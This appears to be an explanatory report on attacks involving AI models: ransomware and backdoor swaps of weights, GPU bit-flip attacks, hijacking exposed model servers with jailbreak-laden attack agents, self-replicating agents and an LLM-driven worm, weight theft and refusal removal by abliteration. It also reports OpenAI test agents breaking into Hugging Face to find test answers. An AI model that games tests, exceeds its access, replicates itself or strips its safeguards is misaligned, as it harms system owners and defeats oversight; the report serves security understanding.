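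Some press coverage went further than this evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the program "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass". In a passage about what such an attack could cost a company, Clark wrote only that a single run encrypts every model on shared storage.

The Langflow server was also very probably a honeypot, or decoy. Clark never says so, but someone had planted text on it for intruders to find. His first report also says that a file JADEPUFFER saved was "inside the jail and logged as a captured artifact". A jail is a closed environment that keeps a program away from the rest of a machine. The server still had the same flaw when JADEPUFFER came back, which is normal for a honeypot but would be careless of a real owner.

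If the server was a decoy, its Docker socket and the host behind it may have been imitations, and no company lost a model in this attack. The evidence would still show what JADEPUFFER wanted to do and what its software can do. By contrast, Clark describes the database server in the first campaign as a victim's production system, and nothing in his account suggests that Sysdig set it up.

### What it costs to rebuild a model

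A company can recover encrypted model files if it has a backup or can get the key, although Clark writes that they "cannot be restored". He also says that a company with a backup can restore the model as it was when it made the copy, losing only the work done since, which he thinks could amount to weeks or months of training. In the same report, he recommends keeping offline copies.

Clark estimates that a company without a backup would spend $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild each fine-tuned model it uses in its business. The estimate covers the engineers' work and computing time for several training runs, though Clark says a single run is fairly cheap. He does not give the model size, GPU hours or wages he assumed, so readers cannot check the figures. Sysdig also has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

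The cost in a particular case could fall well outside this range. An operator who serves an unmodified open-weight model can download it again for almost nothing. A company with several fine-tuned models on the same disk could lose them all at once, and if the training data was there too, it would have to rebuild the data before retraining them. RAND cites training costs for frontier models far above Clark's range, but their developers have copies on many machines, so ransomware on one server would be unlikely to destroy every copy.

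### Changing a model without notice

An attacker with permission to change weight files can replace them instead of encrypting them. The new weights might contain a backdoor triggered by a particular word or phrase in the input. To make a convincing replacement, the attacker needs a copy of the original weights and enough computing power to retrain them. This is easiest with open-weight models, since anyone can prepare the altered version in advance. If the attacker puts the altered version in the model registry, every server that loads the model from there will run it after its next restart. A server can detect the swap if the weight files are signed and it checks the signature.

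An attacker may find it simpler to change the software around the model. An inference server or gateway relays every prompt to the model and every answer to the user. An attacker who can edit this software could add hidden instructions to prompts, rewrite answers or substitute a different model. The original weight files would stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the tampering.

In Microsoft's RAGFlow case and through the poisoned LiteLLM packages, attackers had the kind of access needed to alter a model's weights or answers, but they went after credentials. Researchers have not reported such changes in any of the campaigns described so far. Attackers may have little use for them, since mining and stolen keys bring in money more directly. A small change in a model's answers might also go unnoticed.

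### Flipping bits in GPU memory

In laboratories, researchers have altered models without permission to change any of their files. They used Rowhammer, an attack that exploits a physical weakness of memory chips. These chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. When a program rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows, charge can leak in a neighbouring row, and a bit there may flip between 0 and 1. The program never accesses the neighbouring row, so the barriers that normally keep one user out of another's memory do not stop it.

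Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first such attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. They used the A6000, which is common in workstations and also available from cloud providers. An attacker and a victim took turns on the same GPU. The attacker first tested their own memory for bits that would flip, and found eight. Just before the victim loaded a model, the attacker released a piece of memory containing one of these bits. The software that manages GPU memory immediately reused that piece to store some of the victim's weights, and the attacker then flipped the bit.

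One wrong bit can ruin a model because of the way computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1024)

The highest bit of the exponent is worth 16. In a typical small weight this bit is 0, and changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the error spreads through every later step of the computation. Flipping a bit in the fraction has little effect. When the researchers used two weak bits that fell in the fraction, the average accuracy of five image-recognition models stayed within 0.02 percentage points of the original 71.26%. Flipping the highest exponent bit lowered the average to 0.08%.

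The middle columns of the table below show each model's accuracy before and after that exponent flip. The last column comes from a later attack on the same type of GPU, in which researchers changed a single program instruction and left the weights unchanged.

| Image-recognition model | Original accuracy | After one flipped bit in a weight | After one changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
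| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The figures for flipped weights are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model. Those attempts took about half an hour, but eight were usually enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy.

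*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack with the changed instruction. The researchers flipped a bit in the tables that record which GPU memory belongs to which program. This let an ordinary program read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including other users' data. They then altered one instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of the arithmetic for AI models. The models ran at nearly the same speed as before, and checking their weights would not have revealed the change. The researchers also used their control of the GPU to gain administrator access to the whole machine, which would let a real attacker use every other method in this section.

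Both attacks assume that the GPU's error correction (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single wrong bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues measured that ECC slowed AI programs by 3 to 10%, and it also takes up about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default.

NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has since described an attack that defeats it. The attack hammers the important rows much harder and produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the first attack. Some flips were too close together for ECC to repair. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, warned its security contacts that ECC had stopped the two earlier attacks but not this one.

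When ECC on the A6000 detects two wrong bits together, the GPU ends every program running on it and needs a reset. Restarting the model alone would not help. The researchers caused this about once an hour. At 18 minutes per reset, a figure they took from another study, a cloud provider's machine would be out of service 22.7% of the time. The GPU also replaces each damaged row with a spare, but has only eight spares for each section of memory. The researchers used them up within 18 hours, after which the card qualified for return as defective.

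The researchers also gained administrator access to the machine with ECC on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack works with ECC on against four NVIDIA workstation cards, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. They rented the other three, and the cloud provider did not let them turn ECC on.

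Flipping bits in a language model may let an attacker do more than make it produce nonsense. *TFL* (2026) presents a way to change selected answers by flipping at most 50 bits. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes an attack that aims to make a model generate text endlessly, which would tie up the server. The attack targets models divided into many specialised parts, and flips bits in the component that chooses which parts to use.

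Many such studies change the bits with software instead of hammering real memory. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), these studies show what would happen if an attacker could flip exactly the right bit. A real attacker can flip only the weak bits in a particular chip. But the paper also lists physical attacks on language models, including one that flipped bits in GPU memory to make a model ignore its safety training.

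None of these papers describes an attack on a real victim. The attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the model, and the GPU must have a vulnerable type of memory. Lin and colleagues produced bit flips on all four of the older workstation cards they tested, but on none of the newer cards and none with high-bandwidth memory, the type in the A100 and H100 GPUs common in large AI data centres. The immediate risk is therefore to people who share or rent workstation cards. The Next Web reports that the *GPUThor* code will become public on 15 November 2026, which may increase that risk.

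## Can malware start a model and put it to work for the attacker?

Attackers already use their victims' models, mostly by sending requests to running instances. An intruder with enough access can also start new instances from weights stored on a server, though there is little evidence of this in real attacks. Malware that brings its own model and runs it on the victim's hardware has appeared only in experiments, as far as published research shows.

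### Using a model at its owner's expense

Sysdig, the security company that reported on JADEPUFFER, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. At first it meant using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models on someone else's account, which Sysdig estimated could cost the victim $46,000 a day in the worst case. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a black market in this access that existed by 2025, with proxy servers that passed customers' requests to stolen accounts. The term now also covers using exposed model servers that require no password. Clark cites a count of about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries.

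The owner is charged fees if the model belongs to an outside provider, and loses processing time if it runs on the owner's own machines. In November 2026, Google warned that thieves were using stolen keys and cloud credentials to run AI workloads and set up proxy services. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, which covers the warning, reports that bills could reach $100,000 within minutes. Like Sysdig's figure, this is a possible cost, not an average.

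*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal group that resold stolen access to models through a commercial marketplace. Cohen and Fogel, of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on a honeypot in 40 days around the start of 2026. The sessions came from several attackers, so this group was responsible for fewer of them than the title of Techzine's article, *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, suggests.

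According to Techzine, attacks on an exposed server begin within hours after it appears in Shodan or Censys results. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy server that Shodan found within three hours. An hour later, strangers were testing what it could do. The decoy received more than 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23% were attempts to find or exploit AI functions. Much of the rest was probably the ordinary scanning that any new server attracts.

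Honeypots record only attempts, but some evidence of successful break-ins also exists. *Defending against autonomous, AI agent exploits* (Desai, 2026) describes a Sysdig case in which an attacker entered an organisation's Amazon cloud account and gained administrator rights in less than ten minutes. The attacker wanted to use Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

### Borrowed models that plan attacks

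A thief can use a stolen model to write emails or answer questions. Since early 2026, researchers have also caught people connecting exposed models to attack tools, so that the model's output determines what the tool does next.

An attacker can put a model to work by running an agent program on a separate machine. The program sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and the settings to use. The program then runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back for the next decision. The attacker doesn't have to install anything on the model's server, and the break-ins come from wherever the agent program runs. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* points out that the server keeps no memory between requests, so the program has to send its full instructions each time. A honeypot can therefore capture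 the whole plan.

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the complete instructions for an attack agent with a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most of the senders were checking which models it had, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed configuration files. One group, expecting a working model, sent the agent's instructions.

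The instructions allowed the model to take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. Its tasks were to scan for new targets, break in through common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The instructions came with definitions of about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet. The operators used the name "Skynet" for a mode in which the model was to keep finding and infecting targets by itself.

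Commercial models often refuse such work, so the operators added a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing. One part described reading passwords and keys as normal software development. Another described the model as a companion devoted to the operator, who would take any refusal as betrayal, and banned words such as "illegal" from the replies. A day later, the model received a request from another address to decode a string, which contained a script for installing a miner, apparently on servers that stream video from home cameras.

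Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an agent "designed to" carry out a full attack without human help. The evidence does not show that it carried one out, because the honeypot recorded the requests without acting on them. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many attackers or victims there were. The same article states that the agent deployed miners and stole credentials, but Symantec's findings show only that its operators wanted it to.

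Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for AI agents, caught three similar attempts on its own decoys. It gives the period as March to May 2026, but the events it dates all happened on 19 and 20 March.

One operator sent a decoy Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an agent for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems to find their flaws, normally with the owner's consent. The instructions required the model to continue for at least 2,000 steps without asking permission, and the operator pointed it at a real French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was directing the attempt. The prompt included a claim of full authorisation for the test, but an authorised tester would have little need to use a stranger's server. Zenity Labs blocked the attempt before it could run.

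Another operator listed the models on an Ollama decoy, then sent definitions for 150 tools from HexStrike AI, an open-source attack kit. This operator named no target and was probably testing the set-up. The remaining operator connected Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to a LiteLLM decoy that accepted a placeholder key. The operator gave the model new instructions to call a login bypass a "Control-Flow Alteration", among other euphemisms, but then sent only test messages such as "hello". The requests also included the name of a GitHub account that was probably the operator's own, so people with little skill or caution evidently try this too.

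In the JADEPUFFER case, Sysdig had to infer the model's role from the attack code, but in June 2026 it could monitor an exposed Ollama server while an operator sent an attack tool's instructions to the hijacked model there. The tool used the server for about 15 hours over two visits. It divided an attack into stages, such as identifying a program, matching it to known flaws and finding passwords in stolen files, and asked the model a narrow question at each stage. In one version, the model could only propose an attack, and a separate program checked whether it had worked, so that the tool did not rely on successes the model had made up.

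The operator rewrote several stages during the first visit. All the targets were on private networks, and some were practice applications with invented names. Clark concludes that the operator was still developing the tool. He leaves open whether its purpose was legitimate, though using the server without permission was not legitimate. He adds that the owner of such a server would see only a heavier load and an open port.

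### Starting new instances from stored weights

A request can be enough to start an instance of a model. Ollama, for example, loads an installed model into memory when it receives a request for it, then unloads the model after a few minutes without use. A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can see which models it holds and start one without malware or administrator rights.

Some of the operators caught this year may have started a model without thinking about it. The operator Sysdig observed in June requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models that Ollama cannot run, which suggests that the operator had switched the tool from a paid service to the free server without changing the names. The other four were open-weight models, but Clark doesn't report which of them the server had, so whether the requests started any model is unclear.

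Ollama will also download a new model on request. According to TechRadar, attackers abused this function when they tried to make GreyNoise's decoy contact their own server. They do not seem to have wanted the models.

To start a private model that is not yet open to requests, or many copies of one, an attacker needs control of the orchestrator or an account that may run jobs. The ShadowRay attackers had such access but used it to start miners. An attacker with stolen cloud credentials could also rent GPUs in the victim's name and load a model onto them. This may be part of what Google meant by AI workloads, but in none of the campaigns described so far is an intruder confirmed to have started copies of a victim's private model. Attackers who only want a model's answers have little reason to start one while so many running models accept requests from anyone.

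### Copying a model to the next machine

Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, describes malware families that query a hosted language model while running on the infected machine, so their makers don't have to prepare all the code in advance. If the provider cancels the API key, the malware loses access to the model. Malware with its own model would avoid this weakness, but it would have to move many gigabytes of weights and find a GPU with enough memory to hold them.

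In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could copy a model to another machine and start it there. They set up pairs of machines, one holding an agent and a set of weights and the other running a web application with a single easy flaw and no defences. The agent had to break in, find login details, copy the weights across and start an inference server. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

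| Model that ran the attack | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

The GPT and Claude models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen weights that the researchers had stored on the attacking machine. These runs show that an agent can break into a machine and start a model there from stored weights, but they did not test whether a closed model could escape with its own weights. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out that the Qwen weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead.

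The researchers also tried to make the process repeat. They placed Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy of itself there. That copy spread to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland spread to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. At 16 bits per parameter, each step would have required transferring about 54 gigabytes.

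The demonstration used prepared machines, each with an easily exploited flaw, a large enough GPU and an entry that pointed to the next target. When Air and colleagues repeatedly ran a self-continuing version in the laboratory with two other Qwen models, only 3 of 48 runs produced a working copy.

### The University of Toronto's worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to choose its attacks. They describe it in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which the team, led from the University of Toronto, released as a preprint in June while it was still under peer review.

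An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so operators can stop it by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. The WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's health service in 2017 through a flaw Microsoft had fixed months earlier. The Toronto worm examines each machine and uses the model to suggest a weakness and a way to exploit it. If the attempt fails, the worm tries something else, so patching one flaw doesn't block its other attacks.

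The model was a publicly available one from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Other software supplied it with reference material and handled routine steps that small models tend to get wrong. Guan and colleagues think this software is why a model of that size did so well, when earlier evaluations had found such models too weak to be dangerous. They withheld the details that would help someone rebuild the worm.

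The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux and Windows systems and simulated smart devices. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator's rights on 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The preprint gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified.) The worm could alter its own records, so the researchers also checked the machines directly.

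The worm succeeded in 44% of its attempts to exploit a weakness. In two-thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in the code or in the use of a tool. Other copies made up for these failures by trying again on the same machines. After taking over a machine, the worm installed a copy of itself 88% of the time.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them, because its reference material included public information about the flaws. It could therefore exploit new flaws without retraining, as long as someone else had found and described them.

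### How infected machines borrow a GPU

Most machines on a company network could not run this model. In the worm's design, a copy on such a machine sends its requests to an infected machine with a suitable GPU. That machine runs the model, at no cost to the attacker, and sends back a decision for the copy to carry out. Even a cheap camera or printer can therefore serve as a base for further attacks. If one GPU machine is busy or goes offline, the requests go to another, so defenders have no central server to shut down.

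The main runs did not fully test this arrangement. The researchers ran all 15 outbreaks at once with only 30 GPUs, so they put the GPUs in a shared pool outside the test networks. Each copy passed its questions to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the machine where the outbreak began, which forwarded them to the pool. Disconnecting that one machine would presumably have left every copy without a model.

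In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator's access to machines with real GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), it started the model there, along with a new copy of itself that used the model. The claim that the worm can sustain itself on stolen computing power therefore combines the results of two experiments. The worm did not spread through a network using only captured GPUs in either experiment.

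Much would depend on how many suitable GPUs a worm could find. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them large enough to run this model. Many company networks still have none. On such a network, the worm would need to reach infected GPU machines elsewhere, and a firewall that blocked outgoing connections would prevent this.

### Would the worm survive on a defended network?

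The researchers made the test network easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could connect to every other machine. The network had no antivirus software or active firewall, nobody tried to stop the worm, and the worm did nothing to hide itself. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones or survive active defenders. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rates the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation. It adds that patching machines, dividing networks and cancelling stolen credentials would still block the worm's paths.

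Guan and colleagues reply that the failed attempts reflect the coding ability of a small model and should become rarer as models improve. Palisade's results support this view. Claude Opus went from 6% to 81% between versions released nine months apart. An open-weight Qwen model scored 0%, and its successor of the same size scored 13%.

But better coding would remove only some of the limits. A stronger model may find weaknesses that a weaker one misses, but it still needs a weakness to exploit and a connection to the machine that has it. The researchers say they deliberately left out ways for the worm to hide, and that a worm with administrator's rights could delete logs or imitate normal traffic. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and trying to hide might slow the worm or introduce new mistakes.

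The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. WannaCry, by comparison, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to speed up this kind of worm. For now, a company that monitors its network would have a fair chance of noticing the worm before it spread far.

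### Why refusals and account bans do not reach a local model

A company that hosts a model can monitor requests, limit their number and close accounts that break its rules. It also trains the model to refuse some requests. These controls still have some effect on thieves who use stolen keys, which is why the operators in Symantec's case needed a jailbreak. But the closed account belongs to the key's owner, and the thief can switch to another key.

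If the model runs on a captured machine, its developer never sees the requests and has no account to close. The developer also cannot withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded. Guan and colleagues deliberately used no hosted models or stolen keys to show that the worm did not need them, so even perfect controls at every AI company would not have stopped it.

The refusals a model learned in training remain in its weights. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of Palisade's 124 runs, even though it was running on the researchers' own hardware. But someone who controls the machine can keep rewording a request, with no provider to notice the repeated attempts, or alter the weights until the model stops refusing. Models altered in this way are already in circulation, and Sysdig's June visitor requested by name a version of Meta's Llama with its guardrails removed.

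## Has malware stolen model weights, and what would a theft change?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of malware copying a leading AI developer's secret model weights. Private weights have leaked, but in the best-known cases the likely source was someone who already had access to them. Malware could still have stolen weights without the public knowing, because a careful thief may leave no trace and a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it.

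### Leaks and thefts on record

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, but it was probably one of the many people Meta had approved. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Other people quickly copied both sets of files, so neither company could have taken them back.

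In October 2022, NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, reported that intruders had entered its code repositories. Files that seemed to contain its image model were soon circulating online. The intruders apparently took stored files, and it is unclear whether they used malware.

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) described several thefts of AI companies' secrets. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and is a former OpenAI board member. In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Google employee, copied large amounts of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's AI chips, and was convicted in January 2026. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes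 of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading developers.

Toner does not describe any of these as a theft of weights. She would have had good reason to mention a confirmed case, because she was telling senators how vulnerable American AI companies are and called models their "crown jewels". The Mercor theft suggests that the large size of model weights does little on its own to prevent theft, because a leading model's weights are probably about as large as the data the hackers took. But a developer can put tighter limits on the data leaving its own servers.

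In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the agents reached Hugging Face's production database. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to internal datasets and company credentials. None of these accounts reports that the agents took or changed any model's weights.

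### The ShadowInit story

Some articles describe malware that steals weights. According to HEAL Security's *Cyber Attacks Against AI Infrastructure Are in The Rise*, a copy of a Cyber Security News article, malware called ShadowInit enters GPU clusters, sends out private weights and secretly changes models' answers. The attackers supposedly sold stolen model data for as little as $5,000 per 100 megabytes. At one manufacturer, an altered vision model supposedly misjudged defects and stopped the assembly line for 47 minutes. The article names no victim and credits the discovery to the security company Trend Micro.

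The ShadowInit article reproduces three illustrations from a July 2025 report on AI security (Trend Micro, 2025). Neither the report nor Trend Micro's press release about it mentions ShadowInit. One of the illustrations shows how criminals use deepfakes to get past online identity checks, which is unrelated to GPU clusters. Another is a diagram of security controls for AI agents, but the text directly below it in the article claims that the picture "captures a memory snapshot" of the malware.

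The article also prints a short program that is supposed to swap a harmless container for a malicious one while the victim downloads it. The program edits the contents of the victim's request instead of the requested file. A download request normally has no contents, so the victim would receive an empty file. The price is also odd, because at $5,000 per 100 megabytes, a 2-terabyte model would cost $100 million, more than the reported cost of training GPT-4.

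Introl's *AI Infrastructure Security Operations*, a company blog post, repeats the main claims almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. No first-hand report on ShadowInit seems to be available, and given the faults in the article, the malware may not exist.

Attackers could still break into the servers that run AI models. At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, one team combined four flaws to break into Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, according to Trend Micro. Another team exploited a flaw in the NVIDIA software that lets containers use GPUs. An intruder who takes over an inference server can usually read the weights loaded on it.

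### What a thief could do with the weights

A thief avoids the cost of training and also escapes the developer's monitoring, which can catch serious misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic discovered that people had used its Claude models in ways that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic could discover this partly because it oversees the systems Claude runs on. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It probably would not have discovered the misuse if the same people had used a stolen copy.

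A thief can also remove the model's refusals. One way is to train it further on examples in which it answers harmful requests. This takes far less computing power than the original training. Another way, called abliteration, needs little or no training. Someone records the model's internal activity while it reads requests that it refuses and requests that it answers. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, and the average difference between the two groups gives a "refusal direction", r, which is then scaled to length 1. The weights are edited so that each layer's output, x, loses the part that points in this direction:

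new x = x − (r · x) r

The term r · x measures how strongly the output points towards refusal. Without this part, the model answers most requests it would have refused before, sometimes with a small loss of quality. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models, though many are probably variants of one another. Neither method gives a model new knowledge.

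People can sometimes use a jailbreak to get past a hosted model's refusals without having its weights. But the Center for AI Safety notes that the developer can block jailbreaks as it discovers them. A jailbreak that works once on a stolen copy will keep working.

Having the weights also makes it easier to find new jailbreaks. A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers, but someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the answer, then have a computer search for wording that defeats the safeguards. The thief could then use that wording against the developer's own service, which runs the same model.

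### What the thief would still need

A thief needs enough GPUs to run the model. The minimum number is roughly:

number of GPUs = size of the weights ÷ memory per GPU

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it would fill the memory of 25 GPUs that have 80 gigabytes each. At 4 bits per parameter, seven would be enough. These figures leave little or no room for the temporary memory the model uses while answering. A government could easily obtain this many GPUs, and a well-funded criminal group could probably rent them. A company that wanted to sell the model to millions of customers would need far more.

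The thief also needs software that can run the model. Public inference servers such as vLLM support published designs, but a leading developer may use a secret design and its own software. The thief would then have to work out how the model's computations fit together and write code to run them. They would also need the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered tokens the model takes as input and may be stored separately from the weights. These problems would delay a skilled team but probably not stop it.

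A stolen model also becomes outdated, because the thief does not receive the developer's later versions. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, cite an estimate of how quickly training methods improve. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months:

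computing power needed after t months = original computing power × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, matching the original model would take an eighth of the computing power. If all of GPT-4's reported $78 million training cost had gone on computing, matching it two years later would cost about $10 million, even without cheaper chips. The rate of this decline may have changed since 2023, but a thief who mainly wants to save money on training has to use the weights soon.

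### Would a theft matter if open models are nearly as good?

People who want much stronger protection for weights argue that after a theft, the developer can no longer add safeguards, restrict access or shut the model down everywhere if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

Sceptics reply that criminals can already download a capable open-weight model and remove its refusals. The Chinese company Moonshot acknowledges that its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News. Moonshot also claims that Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but these are the company's own results on one kind of task, and they don't show that the models are equal overall. Still, if open models are only a few months behind, as sceptics often argue, a theft gives criminals abilities they would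 soon have had anyway.

A few months could matter a great deal for a model whose developer has limited its release. Hindustan Times reports that in April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Such a restriction can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. If attackers stole the weights, defenders would lose that time, and might not know it.

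Theft also differs from open release because defenders do not get an unrestricted copy of the model. More than 70 companies signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that open-weight models help people discover and fix vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's experience that month supports their argument. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News.

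The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for a model with a close open-weight equivalent and much weaker for one well ahead of every open model, particularly if the developer has restricted access to it.

### Copying abilities through distillation

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model and uses the answers to train another. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, the developer can choose prompts that target particular skills, such as programming. Companies often distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner.

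The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million responses from its models. That averages about 670 per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six companies based in China of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

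Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that distillation is standard across the industry and that using closed models for it has long been a grey area. It notes that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the American developer xAI has distilled from OpenAI. The writer helps build the Olmo models, which also rely on distillation, so he has direct knowledge of the practice and an interest in defending it.

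Sceptics can argue that guarding the weights protects less than it seems to, because a rival can obtain some of a model's abilities through distillation, which involves paying for the model's answers and training another model on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can copy a model's main abilities without its safety measures.

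But distillation can't reproduce a whole model. The rival needs a capable model of its own to train, along with the computing power and staff to do it. Toner says that public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and she doubts that it is the main reason they have kept up. Distillation also requires access to the original model's answers, so outsiders can't distill a model that only its developer's employees can use, though they could still steal it.

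Developers can also make distillation harder. The simplest way is to close suspicious accounts, although some will belong to legitimate customers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to choose a model's words so that its written reasoning is poor training material. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, models trained on this reasoning did much worse than models trained on ordinary output, even when the original model was equally accurate in both cases.

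Many developers hide the full reasoning their models produce before answering, partly because rivals could train on it. This protection can fail. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (October 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Despite the headline, the finding is not evidence that a Chinese company used the flaw.

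### Are training methods worth more than weights?

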